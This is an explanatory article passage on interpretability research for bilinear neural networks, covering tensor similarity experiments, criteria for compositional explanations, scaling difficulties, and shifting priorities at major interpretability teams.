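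A related experiment shows that the measure can identify which ability changed. The researchers trained a network on the digits 0 to 4, added the others one at a time, then removed the 9 from the training data and finally put it back. When they compared checkpoints on the output for 9, those trained without the 9 resembled one another and had nearly zero similarity to those trained with it. The same pattern appeared when they compared the checkpoints with the change that learning the 9 had caused in a separately trained network. Comparing raw weights this way would make little sense, because separately trained networks arrange their neurons differently.

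They also trained one bilinear layer with 64 neurons on addition modulo 113, using 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorized these training pairs almost at once. Much later, its accuracy on the remaining pairs jumped from chance to perfect, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Tensor similarity showed that the function kept changing after the jump, which accuracy could not show because it was already perfect. The frequencies the network used to represent the numbers settled only near the end of training, when the loss also reached its lowest value.

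The only deep network the researchers tested was a language model with two layers of bilinear attention and 2.9 million parameters. Comparing its 101 checkpoints by their outputs or raw weights mostly distinguished the earliest from the rest. Tensor similarity divided the training into several distinct periods, but the researchers did not find out what had changed between them. Because the model had no MLP layers, the experiment provides no evidence about stacks of bilinear MLP layers, and the tests on images and addition used only one layer each.

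Gaussian inputs are also a strange choice for language. A random vector is almost never the embedding of a token, and a sequence of such vectors doesn't correspond to any text. A commenter on the post worried that differences on random strings would dominate the score. The reply was that sensitivity to such inputs is an advantage, since it can reveal behavior that ordinary data misses. Unusual inputs do matter for finding a backdoor, but two language models that agree on all realistic text could still get a low score. Another option mentioned in the reply is to weight the inner product by the covariance of real data, but the score would then depend on a dataset again.

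The paper includes a small test of other input distributions, in which one-layer networks had to find the second-largest of four numbers. The correlation between tensor similarity and output similarity was above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions and 0.61 for the ninth. In the ninth, the last number was always −10, so many of the weights had no effect on the answer. On distributions symmetric around zero, the networks got at most about half the answers right, because without biases they gave the same output for x and −x.

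### What would count as an explanation

Tensor similarity can show that two networks differ and which output the difference affects, but not what either network is doing. To explain a network, researchers have to divide it into parts, which they can do in many ways. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for choosing among them. A good explanation should be compositional, meaning that people can describe each part separately and the parts combine to give the whole. It should also be faithful and concise.

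Their test of faithfulness applies to every part of the network as well as its final output. The description of a part must be enough to reconstruct what that part computes, to within a chosen error. The description "detects curves" would usually fail, because many different functions detect curves. An eigenvector and its eigenvalue would pass as a description of one term in the eigendecomposition of an interaction matrix.

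Gauderis and colleagues measure conciseness as the length of a description of the parts and their connections, plus the effort of relating those parts to ideas people already have. Rewriting a network in a shorter form improves the explanation only if the reduction in length is at least as large as any increase in effort.

In one earlier example, replacing (a − b)a + (a + b)b with a² + b² shortens the description, and the new parts are at least as easy to understand. In another, three features lie at 120 degrees in a plane, and the sum of their three squares equals 1.5 times the sum of two squares along new axes. This description is also shorter, but if the three original directions stood for things people can name, the new axes mix them, and the explanation may be worse.

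The second quantity is hard to measure because it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always improves an explanation if the measure of length assigns shorter descriptions to networks that are easier to interpret. The main question is whether any such measure exists for real networks. They relate this question to a conjecture that the important behavior of capable systems is mostly understandable to people, but say that their formal results do not depend on the conjecture.

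Small errors in individual layers can also compound into a large error in the network's output. In a plain stack of bilinear layers, a 1% error in the size of a layer's input causes an error of about 2% in its output. If each layer adds another 1%, the total is about 7% after three layers and 87% after six. Normalization would remove errors that only change a vector's length, but not errors in its direction. Checking each layer separately is therefore not enough for a deep network unless the allowed errors are very small.

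Gauderis and colleagues suggest using tensor networks to automate the search for good explanations, because they allow efficient calculation of both an explanation's error and its description length. Tensor similarity could measure the error, but for deep networks it could rule out a correct explanation that divides the computation among the layers differently.

### Is it practical?

The most common objection to expanding a whole network is the number of terms. Multiplying out a stack of bilinear layers with a residual stream, and counting each combination of earlier terms once, gives two terms for one layer, x and B(x). Two layers give 5 terms, three give 20, four give 230, five give 26,795, and six give about 359 million. Attention heads would add many more.

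Redwood Research ran into this problem when it split ordinary networks into terms by the number of factors that interact. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt say that third-order terms already caused computational difficulties, and that by the fifth order the expressions were very hard to evaluate efficiently. Greenblatt now thinks the approach is probably wrong because it doesn't match how models work. Riggs agrees that the expansion would fail for bilinear transformers for the same reason.

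The objection applies to methods that list the terms, but the recursion never lists them. A second objection from Shlegeris and Greenblatt is harder to answer. A protein is a useful unit in biology because its parts are attached to one another much more strongly than to anything else, but networks may have no comparable units. If so, any description simpler than the weights would lose a lot, and exact algebra would only make that loss easier to measure.

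A researcher who helped develop tensor similarity has struggled to decompose these networks into parts with clear meanings. The χ-net algorithm leaves few dimensions, but dense connections between layers make it hard to explain later features in terms of earlier ones. Rotating the axes can reduce the number of connections, but only to a limited extent because the axes must stay at right angles.

Riggs recommends bilinear transformers to anyone doing interpretability research on models below a billion parameters, as an easier place to test ideas, but also reports being unable to interpret one the size of GPT-2 small and finding even toy tasks hard. The recommendation still makes sense, because a method that fails on a network whose algebra is fully known is unlikely to work on a SwiGLU model. But Riggs's account gives no reason yet to expect that a company could train a large bilinear model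 and then explain it.

Few people have tried to analyse whole networks of bilinear layers, and in early 2026 Riggs put the number working on this full time at four or five. Meanwhile, two of the largest interpretability teams have turned away from seeking complete explanations of any kind of network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that have to be solved for advanced AI to go well. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or in 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehavior and to monitor models that may do more of their reasoning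 without putting it into words.

Bilinear networks may still be explainable, even though both teams changed course. But their decisions affect who is likely to find out, because a new architecture would have to be trained, scaled up and explained before it could help with the models companies already use.
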